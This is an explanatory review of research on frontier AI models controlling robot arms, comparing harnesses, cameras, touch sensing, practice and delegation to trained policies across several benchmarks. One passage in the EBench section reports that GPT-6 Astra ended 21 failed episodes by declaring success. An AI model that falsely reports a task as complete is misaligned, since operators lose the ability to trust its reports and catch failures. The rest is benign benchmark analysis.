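A larger test suggests that VIA's 24 out of 25 came on fairly easy tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on Ember-0, a benchmark in which the robotics company XDOF has a two-armed robot attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. The tasks include tying a knot, spreading out a T-shirt and tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of attempts. Two months later, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2 percent. It also spread out the T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

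Each model made 480 attempts, so a gain of that size can't be due to chance. The newer model still failed more often than it succeeded, but XDOF expects models to reach the benchmark's maximum score soon.

Astra's results range from 2 of 20 on Robocurve's puzzle to 60 of 60 in VIA's simulation, so loose summaries can mislead. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, posted that switching to Astra had taken his laboratory's system to about 99 percent on all benchmarks overnight, according to 徐. Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) reports that in a study Nvidia published in October, an Astra-based agent scored 74.8 percent on the simulation benchmark RoboLab, compared with 51.0 percent for the best specialized model. The agent had a clear lead but still failed about one attempt in four.

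OpenAI has responded with a reorganization instead of a technical report. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team as its general-purpose AI models start running* that the company broke up its separate robotics team in November. Researchers joined the main research group, and the hardware and applied groups moved to a division under the company's president, Greg Brockman. According to Radar Digital, OpenAI had favored models that represent how the physical world works, such as those for generating video, but changed its mind after its general models turned out to handle robot tasks. The company says that it wants to build robots faster and that robotics remains a long-term goal.

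OpenAI had also closed a robotics team in 2020. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba explained at the time that robots lacked the mass of data that the internet provides for text. The new decision is a large bet on Hausman's version of the Bitter Lesson, in which knowledge from text and images makes up for missing robot data. It shows what OpenAI believes, but outsiders can't check the company's own results. Researchers outside OpenAI disagree about how much this approach can achieve. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could do both the reasoning and the movements. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thinks that Astra is too slow and too large to take over everything, and that robots will still need a small model on board in case the connection fails.

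### What the differences between models prove

VIA is close to a fair test of whether better general models are also better at moving objects, because it kept the robot, the tasks and the tools the same. The differences between OpenAI's three models are too large to be chance. Each model ran 60 episodes, and the results are consistent with true success rates of 27 to 51 percent for Terra, 61 to 83 percent for Sol and at least 94 percent for Astra.

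Tuning is unlikely to explain Astra's lead. Hu and colleagues probably didn't design the tools around Astra, because Opus 4.8 was the strongest available model for much of the project. Familiarity with the tasks is harder to rule out, since five of the six come from public benchmarks that a newer model may have seen in training. But the researchers invented the rainbow task, and without the virtual gripper Astra solved it in at least eight of ten episodes, compared with five for Sol and two for Fable.

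It is much less clear that size made the difference. Hu and colleagues label the models "medium", "large" and "extra", but these are product tiers, and the models also differ in age and training. Astra is from a later generation than Terra and Sol. OpenAI attributes it to advances in several stages of training and presents it as the best model for using a computer. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right spot in a screenshot, Astra scores 92.7 percent and Sol 76.9. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, the scores are 95.9 and 83.3. An agent in VIA must click the right point in a picture and judge positions in a 3D scene, so training for screens and technical drawings could have helped it directly, whatever the model's size.

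General ability doesn't explain the results either, at least as measured by the widely used Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In OpenAI's own comparison, Astra scores 61.2 on the index, Sol 60.9 and Claude Fable 5 62.1. Yet without the virtual gripper, Astra succeeded in 93 percent of episodes and the other two in about a quarter. Fable 5.1 scores higher than all three, at 65.7, but dropped or missed Robocurve's block more often than not. The most plausible explanation for Astra's advantage is better spatial vision.

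Hausman's prediction that robots would benefit from progress elsewhere holds up better against this than a simple claim about scale, because progress at operating computers would count as progress elsewhere. OpenAI describes Astra's training only in general terms and has had a robotics team since 2024, so outsiders can't rule out that the model was trained on some robot data.

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train the same kind of model in the same way at several sizes. Brohan and colleagues did this with RT-2, though they used robot data. Making RT-2 eleven times larger improved its performance on unfamiliar objects and surroundings by 19 percentage points, while going from Sol to Astra without the virtual gripper brought a gain of 68 points.

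## What a general model contributes to robot control and what it leaves to engineering

The VIA tests changed the model while keeping the robot and the tools the same. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra in nearly all their Embo-Harness experiments and changed the software around it, one part at a time, to find out what the model can do itself and what engineers still have to supply.

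### One change at a time

Wu and colleagues tested each version of the harness on 20 simulated tasks from RoboLab, running each task three times for a total of 60 episodes per version. The starting version copied the setup of the VLA π0.5. The model received the instruction and two small images, one from a fixed camera and one from a wrist camera, and output joint angles for the arm to reach over the next 15 time steps. The researchers then tried several settings for one part of the harness, kept the one they judged best and moved on to the next part.

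| Setting kept at each stage | Success on the 20 tasks |
|---|---|
| Starting version | 43.3% (26 of 60) |
| Target poses instead of joint angles | 43.3% (26 of 60) |
| 8 time steps per command instead of 15 | 58.3% (35 of 60) |
| More reasoning before each answer | 65.0% (39 of 60) |
| Images of 640 × 360 pixels instead of 224 × 126 | 83.3% (50 of 60) |
| Several commands in one answer | 90.0% (54 of 60) |
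| Correcting movements proposed by a VLA | 96.7% (58 of 60) |

Target poses earned their place by saving time, since the average episode took 8.6 minutes instead of 13.6.

With 60 episodes per version, chance could plausibly explain any gap smaller than about 17 points when success is around 65 percent, or about 11 points when it is around 90 percent. Of the steps in the table, only the change in image size produced a larger gap. Picking the best of several noisy results at every stage also inflates the final score, because a lucky version is more likely to be picked. The 96.7 percent is therefore a poor guide to how the finished system would do on other tasks.

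### The full test on RoboLab-120

RoboLab-120 is a set of 120 tabletop pick-and-place tasks. Some depend on recognizing a color or type of object, some on counting or spatial relations, and others on stacking objects or turning them over. Embo-Harness succeeded in 83.3 percent of episodes. If it did as well on the 20 tuning tasks as before, its success rate on the other 100 was about 81 percent.

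*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes AMP1, a second harness with a similar score, which helps to check Wu and colleagues' conclusions. AMP1 was developed at Apple and uses a frontier model that writes Python code during the task to measure the scene and specify the gripper's path. None of the systems below was trained for the specific tasks.

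| System | Type | Success on RoboLab-120 |
|---|---|---|
| AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon | Frontier model | 85.6% |
| Embo-Harness with GPT-6 Astra | Frontier model | 83.3% |
| AMP1 with Claude Opus 5.5 | Frontier model | 82.8% |
| Astranomy with GPT-6 Astra | Frontier model | 74.8% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI with GPT-6 Astra | Frontier model | 57.1% |
| Lakeside | Learned policy | 51.0% |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2% |
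| FLUX 3 Action | World action model | 42.9% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% |

Wu and colleagues compare their result with SenseNova-RoboRSI's 57.1 percent, the best score by an earlier agent in their table. This comparison overstates the advance over earlier agents, because Nvidia's Astranomy had already done much better outside the official leaderboard. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) also reports that standard step limits can significantly understate the model's ability. The lead over learned policies is much more secure.

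The gap comes partly from how well each system understands the request. When RoboLab's instructions omit object names or attributes, FLUX 3 Action drops from 42.9 to 28.4 percent and π0.5 drops to about 15, while AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon still reaches 84.0. Learned policies also tend to complete part of a task and then stop. *RoboLab* reports that on the most complex tasks, π0.5 earned 44 percent of the available partial credit but finished only 13.5 percent of episodes.

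The best systems already score close to the maximum the benchmark allows. Bagherieh and colleagues examined the 173 episodes that AMP1 failed with Gemini 4 Argon and traced 121 of them to flaws in the benchmark. One task involves a pomegranate 115 mm across, but the gripper opens only 85 mm. In another, the robot must put cartons on a closed box, but the scoring program checks whether they are inside it. On the 95 tasks without such flaws, AMP1 succeeded 96.2 percent of the time. A two-point difference between the best harnesses therefore means little.

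RoboLab-120 is also kind to slow models, since the simulation pauses while they think. It uses rigid objects and includes few contact-rich tasks.

Wu and colleagues also compared the starting and finished versions on a real Franka arm.

| Real-robot task | Starting version | Finished harness |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Packing fruit into a basket | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Turning on the faucet of a toy sink | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
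| Putting flowers in a vase | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Total | 7 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The overall improvement is probably real. The remaining failures mostly involved small targets. The faucet's switch was hard to locate precisely, and the wrist camera could barely see the opening of the vase when the gripper tilted.

### Images, cameras and inverse kinematics

Larger images raised the success rate from 65.0 percent at the smallest size to 71.7 percent at 320 × 180 pixels and 83.3 percent at 640 × 360. In the smallest images, a cup a few centimeters wide may cover only a handful of pixels.

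When Wu and colleagues removed the wrist camera, success fell from 65.0 to 30.0 percent, a drop far too large to be chance. Their model was left with a single fixed view, in which a small near object looks much like a large distant one. Two fixed cameras resolve that ambiguity, and so does one camera that moves with the gripper, so not every robot needs a wrist camera. With Claude Opus 5.5, AMP1 succeeded in 82.8 percent of episodes with all its cameras and did nearly as well with fewer, at 80.8 percent with only the two fixed cameras and 80.0 percent with only the wrist camera.

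GPT-6 Astra initially did equally well with joint angles and with target poses, but when asked for joint angles it often wrote its own inverse kinematics code. It produced the angles directly only about 30 percent of the time, mostly for simple or repeated movements. When Wu and colleagues ruled out such code, success fell from 43.3 to 20.0 percent with absolute joint angles and from 48.3 to 16.7 percent with changes in joint angle. The model can partly work out how joints move an arm, but a standard inverse kinematics calculation works much better.

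GPT-6 Astra was also poor at timing. It moved the gripper about the same distance per command whether Wu and colleagues gave it 4 time steps or 30. RoboLab's controller runs at 15 Hz, so an 8 cm movement takes about half a second over 8 steps and two seconds over 30. At the slower speed, the robot may run out of steps before it finishes the task. The success rate was only 21.7 percent with 30 steps per command, and 15.0 percent when the model chose the number of steps itself.

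Other researchers got different results when they let the model choose how to divide up movements. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that this improved performance. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, found practically no difference from a fixed limit of 20 steps. They tested GPT-6 Astra on the 42 two-armed tasks of RoboDojo, also changing one part at a time, and scored each version out of 100 with partial credit. The best way to divide up movements apparently depends on the rest of the harness. All these systems still leave the path between target poses to ordinary software, with good reason. When GPT-6 Astra had to specify each of the eight steps itself, success fell from 58.3 to 40.0 percent.

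### Plans, reminders and practice

Wu and colleagues tried having the model write a plan of subtasks before it started. It succeeded in 61.7 percent of episodes with the plan and 65.0 percent without it. They also had a model analyze failed episodes and turn the lessons into 12 general reminders, such as to grasp an object near its stable center and to confirm that it has been picked up. With the reminders, success was 60.0 percent. These differences amount to two or three episodes in 60, too few to show that plans and reminders do harm, but neither brought a visible benefit and both made episodes longer.

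The reminders may have failed because they contained only information GPT-6 Astra already had. Experience can help a great deal when it provides facts a model has no other way to get. Bagherieh and colleagues let Claude Opus 5.5 practice each RoboDojo task up to 48 times and keep notes and code between attempts. The only feedback was whether each attempt had succeeded. On layouts it had not practiced, its success rate rose from 26.4 to 84.1 percent.

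In one task, the robot has to take a mahjong tile from a stack and stand it the right way up at the end of a row, but the instruction does not mention the tile's orientation. After one failure and one success, the model compared the final images, found that the symbol was upside down in the failed attempt, inferred which end of a face-down tile is the top, and recorded this. One round later it also learned to open the gripper before reaching for the stack, and its success on new layouts rose from 10 to 100 percent.

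Wang and colleagues saw no clear gain from experience, but they gave the model much less of it. They showed it one expert demonstration per task, and separately had an agent build a library of operations from one practice run per task. The demonstrations did change what the model did, but a single example can correct one mistake without preventing the next. In another mahjong task, the model copied the trick of passing a tile from one arm to the other, then knocked over the whole row at the next step.

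This kind of practice differs from hand-engineering because no person writes the notes. The model still has to practice each task separately, with outside feedback on whether it succeeded.

### How much depends on spatial perception

Wu and colleagues argue that a model without robot training does so well because it perceives space well, and that knowledge of low-level movement matters less. To test this, they asked GPT-6 Astra for the 3D position of the object to be handled in each of the 20 tasks and compared its answers with the true positions.

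| Setting | Average position error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning | 14.1 cm | 58.3% |
| High reasoning | 10.7 cm | 51.7% |
| Extra-high reasoning | 9.1 cm | 65.0% |
| Images of 224 × 126 pixels | 14.1 cm | 65.0% |
| Images of 320 × 180 pixels | 11.6 cm | 71.7% |
| Images of 640 × 360 pixels | 9.1 cm | 83.3% |

Success rates were mostly higher when the model located objects more accurately. The exception was high reasoning, which located objects better than medium reasoning but succeeded slightly less often, a difference small enough to be chance. This is weak evidence that better localization causes success, because more reasoning and sharper images could also improve other abilities, such as detecting that a cup has slipped.

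The errors are also puzzlingly large. A gripper that opens 85 mm has less than 2 cm to spare on each side of a 5 cm block, so a robot that just went to the estimated position would nearly always miss. In Wu and colleagues' videos, the first grasp often fails and the model then adjusts until one works, which suggests how the robot succeeds despite these errors. To adjust, the model has to see, for example, that the gripper is too far to the left, which is easier than giving the block's coordinates in centimeters. Moving closer before estimating also cut the average error to 7.2 cm.

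Wang and colleagues' experiments with depth images support this reading. They used a separate model to predict depth from ordinary camera images. Its distances were wrong by tens of centimeters, but it was usually right about which surfaces were nearer. Across 42 episodes, the gripper's empty grasps fell from 41 to 16, about the same as with exact depth from the simulator. Judging relative depth well seems to be enough for many grasps, provided the model can keep looking and correcting.

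AMP1 offers a stricter test because Bagherieh and colleagues removed spatial information step by step, with 1,200 episodes per version. Without depth, Claude Opus 5.5's score dropped only from 82.8 to 81.1 percent. When it also lost the camera calibration, which gives each camera's position and how it projects the scene, it scored 75.8 percent. In one such episode, it moved the wrist camera to several known gripper positions, matched features between the images and calculated the calibration itself. Its first solution put the camera 2.8 meters up the axis of the gripper. The model worked out that its views could not determine that distance, added two tilted views and solved the problem again.

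The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 could not compensate in this way, and fell from 51.6 to 10.7 percent without the depth, calibration and perception tools. Replacing the images with written descriptions also hurt performance badly, even for Opus 5.5, which dropped to 36.8 percent. Fu and colleagues had found that descriptions worked better than raw images, but this probably no longer holds for newer models.

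Spatial vision is necessary, but other problems now cause most of the best systems' failures. Of the 71 episodes in which Opus 5.5 failed through its own fault, 28 ran out of time, 19 ended with a dropped object and 11 with a collision. Bagherieh and colleagues attributed none to misidentifying an object or its shape, although slightly misjudged positions could have caused some of the drops. In *RoboARCade* (2026), another benchmark of agents controlling robots, visual reasoning errors account for only 2 to 6 percent of the cases where an agent gets stuck. For four of the six agents, choosing the wrong approach was at least as common as imprecision. The remaining failures reported by Wang and colleagues included plans that did not suit the arm, such as trying to flip a tile and place it with one hand.

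The other half of the conclusion, about movement knowledge, is easy to overstate. Wu and colleagues showed that GPT-6 Astra does better when it doesn't have to produce joint angles or step-by-step trajectories. Engineers still have to supply that knowledge, through the inverse kinematics and interpolation they put in the harness. Wu and colleagues also caution that the model may encode more about movement than it can express in long lists of numbers, and that dexterous hands, walking and touch will require more than spatial perception. Their evidence covers a two-fingered gripper and objects that mostly stay still.

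### Sharing control with a VLA

A VLA is fast and has learned from real movements, so a frontier model might do better if it can call on one when useful. Wu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this against GPT-6 Astra working alone.

| Who moves the robot | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 90.0% (54 of 60) | 10.5 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra can hand control to the VLA | 58.3% (35 of 60) | 4.4 minutes |
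| GPT-6 Astra corrects each of the VLA's proposals | 96.7% (58 of 60) | 14.8 minutes |

Handing control to the VLA was much faster but made performance considerably worse. GPT-6 Astra could not tell when the VLA was reliable and left most actions to it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model might delegate better if it had seen the VLA succeed and fail, or had an estimate of the VLA's confidence. When GPT-6 Astra corrected the VLA's proposals instead, it had to check every movement before the robot made it. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the model either accepts up to 15 steps of a learned policy's proposal or replaces them with a short correction.

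Correction clearly beats delegation, but its gain of four episodes in 60 over leaving the VLA out could be luck. Wu and colleagues think the result suggests that the two kinds of model have complementary abilities. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. On matched tasks from five sets of benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra completed every task that the VLA π0.5 completed. The VLA could still be useful for first guesses at individual movements, or for its speed.

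### Hand-built parts that still help

Bagherieh and colleagues tested the Bitter Lesson's prediction that hand-built parts help less, and eventually do harm, as models improve. They ran 13 models on RoboLab-120 with the basic version of AMP1, and again with added routines that suggest grasps, plan collision-free paths and carry out whole pick-and-place movements. The six weakest models did better with the routines, by up to 17.6 points. The three in the middle gained nothing. The four strongest did worse, by up to 7.5 points, although they could ignore the routines.

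This is the clearest support for the prediction so far. According to Bagherieh and colleagues, the routines do harm because they retry failed grasps on their own and report only whether they eventually succeeded, so the model gets no information about what went wrong. Wang and colleagues likewise found no clear benefit for GPT-6 Astra from named skills or from grasp suggestions drawn onto its images.

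Ge and colleagues' tools did help frontier models, but a programming agent had written and revised them for the specific tasks, whereas AMP1's routines were general and the model could not change them. Strong models also write much of this code themselves. In 66 percent of episodes, Opus 5.5 measured a container before putting something in it, and in 61 percent it aligned its grasp with the object's axes, though it had no ready-made function for choosing a grasp.

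Other hand-built parts remain useful even for the best models. AMP1 keeps inverse kinematics and interpolation, and it blocks movements that are out of reach or too fast. On real arms, it also gives the model two functions for checking the arm's state and restarting it after a collision triggers an emergency stop. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials with these functions and in 94 without them. Most of that gain came from packing cans into a bin, where success rose from three to nine out of nine. FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 49 of 108 trials and π0.5 in 30, but neither could restart the arm, so it is fairer to compare them with Opus 5.5's score of 94.

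The design of the interface between model and robot also affects success. On the same 30 RoboLab tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded 25.3 percent of the time with Astranomy and 84.7 percent with AMP1. With Astranomy, the model commands one small movement at a time and cannot run code, while AMP1 lets it program a whole path and correct a 3D model of the scene. Neither interface contains skills for particular tasks, so the engineering behind the improvement is general and should carry over to a new object without further work.

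## Long tasks and precise contact in the EBench tests

GPT-6 Astra's high scores on RoboLab's pick-and-place tasks are weak evidence of how well it handles jobs with many steps or parts that must fit together. EBench, another simulation benchmark, includes both. Its 26 tasks for a wheeled robot with two arms range from putting an apple in a bowl to threading a nut onto a bolt. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra through 510 episodes, 20 for most tasks.

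### The same cameras and one demonstration

GPT-6 Astra received the same camera images as the trained robot models, one overview and one view from each wrist, plus readings of the robot's own position. It had no depth measurements or camera calibration. The trained models had learned from 6,600 demonstrations of these tasks, while GPT-6 Astra got one demonstration per task, which a separate instance of the model had condensed into 10 to 18 captioned images and a written account of the steps. The prompt also contained general advice, such as lifting an object by 1 cm to test the grip before carrying it.

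Under direct control, the simulation paused while GPT-6 Astra computed its next target poses. Depending on the task, an episode could last 1,500 to 5,000 time steps at 30 Hz, or 50 seconds to almost three minutes of robot time.

| Success rate (%) | GPT-6 Astra, direct control | π0.5 | OpenWAM-α |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 tasks | 46.7 | 41.4 | 55.3 |
| 11 short tasks | 73.2 | 52.3 | 65.9 |
| 15 long tasks | 27.3 | 33.4 | 47.6 |
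| 7 tabletop tasks | 20.0 | 29.3 | 42.1 |
| 4 high-precision tasks | 11.3 | 17.5 | 32.5 |

OpenWAM-α, a world action model, was the best of the eight trained models that Yao and colleagues compared task by task. The public leaderboard also lists PICA-WAM, a further-trained version of OpenWAM-α, at 61.4 percent.

The groups overlap, because all four high-precision tasks are also tabletop tasks. Each high-precision figure comes from only 80 episodes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 9 and π0.5 in 14, a difference that could be due to chance, but OpenWAM-α succeeded in 26, which is clearly better than GPT-6 Astra. Precision does not fully explain the tabletop result, because on the other three tabletop tasks, which require two coordinated arms, GPT-6 Astra averaged 31.7 percent and the VLA Qwen-RobotManip 91.7 percent.

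GPT-6 Astra did best on tasks where the difficulty was finding the right object. It moved a thin bookmark from a cluttered desk onto an open book in 90 percent of episodes, while no trained model exceeded 55 percent. It also outscored all eight trained models when the objects, the background and the wording of the instruction changed at once. Yao and colleagues also tested an instruction that was not in the benchmark, which was to place a bookmark and then a pen on the same book. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts without a demonstration. π0.5 and OpenWAM-α never succeeded and often stopped after placing the bookmark.

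### How one long episode failed

In one of the long tasks, the robot has to put three detergent bottles into a basket. In an episode that Yao and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra needed 11 commands to place the first bottle. It then used one command to withdraw the hand and approach the second bottle, a movement that lasted 100 time steps, or 3.3 seconds. The bottle fell over during that movement, and the model received no new image until the movement ended.

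It then had to grasp a bottle that was lying down. It used its remaining 92 commands on that bottle and the third one, which slipped out of the gripper on the way to the basket. Time ran out with two bottles placed.

A bottle tipped over or fell in 19 of GPT-6 Astra's 20 detergent episodes, but the model still completed 11 of them. π0.5 completed all 20 of its detergent episodes. GPT-6 Astra's problem was how much of the available time each recovery took. Across the benchmark, the time limit ended 229 of its 273 failed episodes.

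### Explanations for the failures

Yao and colleagues attribute the long-task failures partly to how long the robot moved between observations. The median command from GPT-6 Astra ran for 48 time steps, or 1.6 seconds. π0.5 computes new actions every 30 steps, and InternW0-Δ, another world action model, every 10. The difference between 48 and 30 steps is modest, so it probably does not explain the detergent results by itself. π0.5 had also learned from demonstrations how to approach a bottle without knocking it over, whereas GPT-6 Astra planned its approaches without anticipating how contact would move objects.

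In the precise tasks, the model has to use color images to infer the height of a surface, the clearance between two parts and the moment of contact. In the peg and nut tasks, every failed episode earned half of the available points because the robot brought the part to the right place but could not insert or thread it. Trained models receive the same images, but they have learned from demonstrations which motions to make in response.

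A single demonstration did not make up for this. In a picture-frame task, the demonstration raised GPT-6 Astra's successes from 1 in 20 to 13 in 20, because it showed how the two arms should share the work. In the gear task, the model succeeded in 3 of 20 episodes both with and without the demonstration. With it, the model moved the gear to the right spot but still usually failed to seat it.

Some failures had nothing to do with precision. GPT-6 Astra ended 21 unsuccessful episodes by declaring success. In seven of them, the dishwasher door was still open. The instruction was only to put the bowls in the dishwasher, so these seven failures are partly due to the benchmark, although the last image of the demonstration showed the door closed.

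*AgentRoboCritic* examines single actions instead of whole episodes. GPT-6 Astra had to state what each action was meant to achieve, and the same model, acting as a critic, then judged from the images whether it had worked. On 400 actions that people also labeled, the critic agreed with them about the outcome in 79 percent of cases. Without the stated intention, agreement fell to 25 percent. The analysis covers 12,163 failed actions from 12 benchmarks, and these were the most common types:

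| What went wrong | Failed actions | Recovered later in the episode |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper did not get or keep hold of the object | 6,523 | 63.7% |
| The robot bumped into or displaced something | 2,711 | 59.1% |
| A held object or tool missed its exact target | 1,908 | 35.7% |
| A movement remained unfinished | 702 | 68.2% |

Three in five failed grasps went wrong as the fingers closed, most often because the fingers pinched only an edge or tip, or closed beside or above the object. Actions that contradicted the model's stated choice of object or order made up 0.2 percent of failures, though this figure excludes wrong plans that the model carried out as stated. About four fifths of the failed actions come from one benchmark, RoboDojo, so the totals mostly describe failures on that benchmark.

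In both analyses, the model usually chooses the right action but misses by a small distance. The analyses differ on the role of time. Yao and colleagues emphasize late feedback, but in *AgentRoboCritic*, the model recovered from misalignment less often than from failed grasps even when it had additional actions. This suggests the model often could not detect how the parts were misaligned, however many chances it had to correct them.

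Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, found a similar pattern on RoboDojo itself, running 50 episodes of each of its 42 tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 22.5 percent, ahead of all 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, averaged 19.3 percent. However, GPT-6 Astra scored lower than DM0.5 on precision tasks (4.0 percent against 16.8) and long tasks (8.3 percent against 19.5). In one mahjong task, the model could pick out the tile that matched its opponent's play but completed none of the 50 episodes, while the best trained policy completed 90 percent. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results do not show whether the cause is a lack of physical knowledge, poor vision or the way the model has to issue commands.

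### Calling a trained policy for help

Trained policies are better at continuous motion, so Yao and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra call one as a tool. The model could hand over control for up to 300 time steps, then received new images and decided what to do next.

| | Direct control | With π0.5 | With InternW0-Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 46.7% | 53.0% | 56.0% |
| Policy without GPT-6 Astra | – | 41.4% | 49.2% |
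| Long tasks | 27.3% | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| High-precision tasks | 11.3% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Tokens per success | 8.1 million | 3.5 million | 4.0 million |
| Cost per success | $16.82 | $4.99 | $5.49 |

Both combinations performed better overall than either of their parts alone, and they used less than half as many tokens per success as direct control. Direct control used so many tokens mainly because of its failures. Each call resends the growing record of the episode, and a failed episode used about three times as many tokens as a successful one.

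In the Embo-Harness experiments by Wu and colleagues, by contrast, handing control to a VLA made GPT-6 Astra perform much worse. The results probably differ because the EBench policies had trained on the EBench tasks. GPT-6 Astra was no better at judging when to delegate in EBench. On the seven tasks where π0.5 alone succeeded in at most 10 percent of episodes, GPT-6 Astra still gave it control for 60 percent of the time steps. The policy also receives only the overall instruction, so GPT-6 Astra cannot have it do a single step and stop.

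Some objects fell when control switched between InternW0-Δ and GPT-6 Astra. In one detergent episode, InternW0-Δ closed the robot's right hand around a bottle that the left hand still held. The right fingers had been commanded to close completely but were still 32.9 mm apart, so they were pressing on the bottle. When control returned to GPT-6 Astra, the harness replaced that command with the measured gap of 32.9 mm, so the fingers probably stopped squeezing. GPT-6 Astra then opened the left hand without telling the right one to keep closing. The bottle tilted, and during a test lift it dropped to the floor, out of reach. The robot put the other two bottles in the basket, then used 20 more calls trying to retrieve the dropped one.

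GPT-6 Astra left a holding arm without a command in this way more than 300 times with each policy. In 17 to 19 percent of those cases, the robot lost its grip or the model reported a problem within two calls. A harness that keeps a closed gripper closed would prevent these slips, but it would not rescue many episodes. Of the 164 episodes that failed with both policies, such a slip was decisive in only 14 with π0.5 and 10 with InternW0-Δ.

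Precise contact remained unsolved because none of the three components was good at it. Even picking the best component for each task in hindsight would give a success rate of just 30 percent on the high-precision tasks.

### Adding touch

Researchers could test Brooks's argument about missing touch data by adding touch sensors and leaving everything else unchanged. A common type of sensor has a soft pad at the fingertip and a small camera behind it that records how the pad deforms. The sensor outputs an image, so a frontier model can accept it like any other image.

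In *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on UniVTAC, a simulated benchmark with eight tasks such as pulling out a key and plugging in an HDMI connector. They ran ten scenes per task and gave the model excerpts from one or two successful demonstrations. For comparison, they list published results for learned controllers, including the action-chunking network ACT by Zhao and colleagues.

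| Controller | Touch | Success on UniVTAC |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | No | 30.9% |
| VITaL, a method from 2025 | Yes | 40.5% |
| ACT with a touch encoder | Yes | 48.0% |
| SimpleTouch, from 2026 | Yes | 70.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 76.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 93.8% |

Among the learned controllers, the two versions of ACT give the cleanest comparison of performance with and without touch, which added 17 points. Touch was not enough to solve every task, and SimpleTouch inserted the HDMI connector in only 3 percent of attempts. GPT-6 Astra inserted it in five of ten attempts without touch and eight of ten with it.

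On a second benchmark, OpenViTac, adding touch raised GPT-6 Astra's average only slightly, from 80.6 to 81.8 percent. The best learned controller with touch, OpenVTLA, scored 68.7 percent, though Yang and colleagues relaxed the success criterion for one of the 11 tasks. Touch helped GPT-6 Astra judge hardness and insert one type of block, but the model did slightly worse with touch at classifying objects by weight, where OpenVTLA scored 89 percent to the model's 40.

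Camera placement may explain part of the difference between the benchmarks. OpenViTac provides a wrist camera for every task, while most UniVTAC tasks have only a fixed one, so touch may have provided information that a close-up view would have given. A larger test by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), reported in *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models*, suggests that this is not the whole explanation. With a wrist camera, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at UniVTAC's task of inserting a tube into a hole in 31 percent of attempts without touch and 99 percent with it.

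Without touch, the model pressed down, pulled back and tried again at nearly the same angle. With touch, it tried other directions and gradually corrected the tube's position and tilt. Wang and colleagues had the model write guidance from expert demonstrations beforehand. One rule was that if the pad deforms more while the tube makes no progress, the robot should back off and change the position or angle. The model could therefore recognize from the touch image that it was stuck and use the guidance to decide what to try next.

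### Practice with the same sensors

If GPT-6 Astra could not do precise work without touch, practice with ordinary cameras should not help much. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction on EBench with the same model, the same cameras and direct control. GPT-6 Astra practiced each task in up to 15 training episodes. After each one, it received a success or failure result, reviewed what it had done and rewrote a short text file of lessons. The researchers then froze the file and ran the 510 test episodes.

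| Success rate on EBench | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 46.7% | 81.7% |
| Long tasks | 27.3% | 76.3% |
| High-precision tasks | 11.3% | 82.5% |

These gains are too large to be chance. The best trained model, PICA-WAM, reached 36.3 percent on the high-precision tasks. However, seven of the 26 tasks use the same arrangement of objects in practice and in the test, so remembered positions could have helped there. On RoboDojo, where the test used separate layouts, the method scored 69.6 percent, the highest on the leaderboard. That fits the large gain Bagherieh and colleagues saw when Claude Opus 5.5 practiced RoboDojo tasks.

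Practice seems to teach the model something that demonstrations do not. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra one demonstration from a different layout of the same RoboDojo task, its success rate fell from 22.9 percent to 17.9 percent with an image demonstration and to 12.9 percent with a text version. The first drop could be chance, but the second is unlikely to be. A successful demonstration contains no missed grasps, so it cannot show the model how its own commands tend to miss or how to recover.

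### Sensors, experience, speed or a stronger model

With practice, the robot solved most of EBench's high-precision episodes without touch, so missing sensors cannot be the only limit. Touch still matters for a task the robot has not practiced, because the robot can use it to learn during the attempt what it would otherwise have to learn through practice.

A shortage of robot demonstrations does not explain the results well either. The trained models had 6,600 demonstrations and still failed most of the high-precision episodes, while GPT-6 Astra needed at most 15 practice episodes per task. It lacked experience of how its own movements turn out. Weaker models also improved when they read the lessons it wrote, so at least some of that experience is useful to other models.

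Model strength matters. With the same RoboDojo interface, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5 percent of episodes, compared with 0.9 percent for the older GPT-5.5. On the precision tasks, though, GPT-6 Astra succeeded only 4.0 percent of the time, compared with zero for GPT-5.5. The stronger model understood the tasks much better but improved little at precise contact until it could practice or sense contact.

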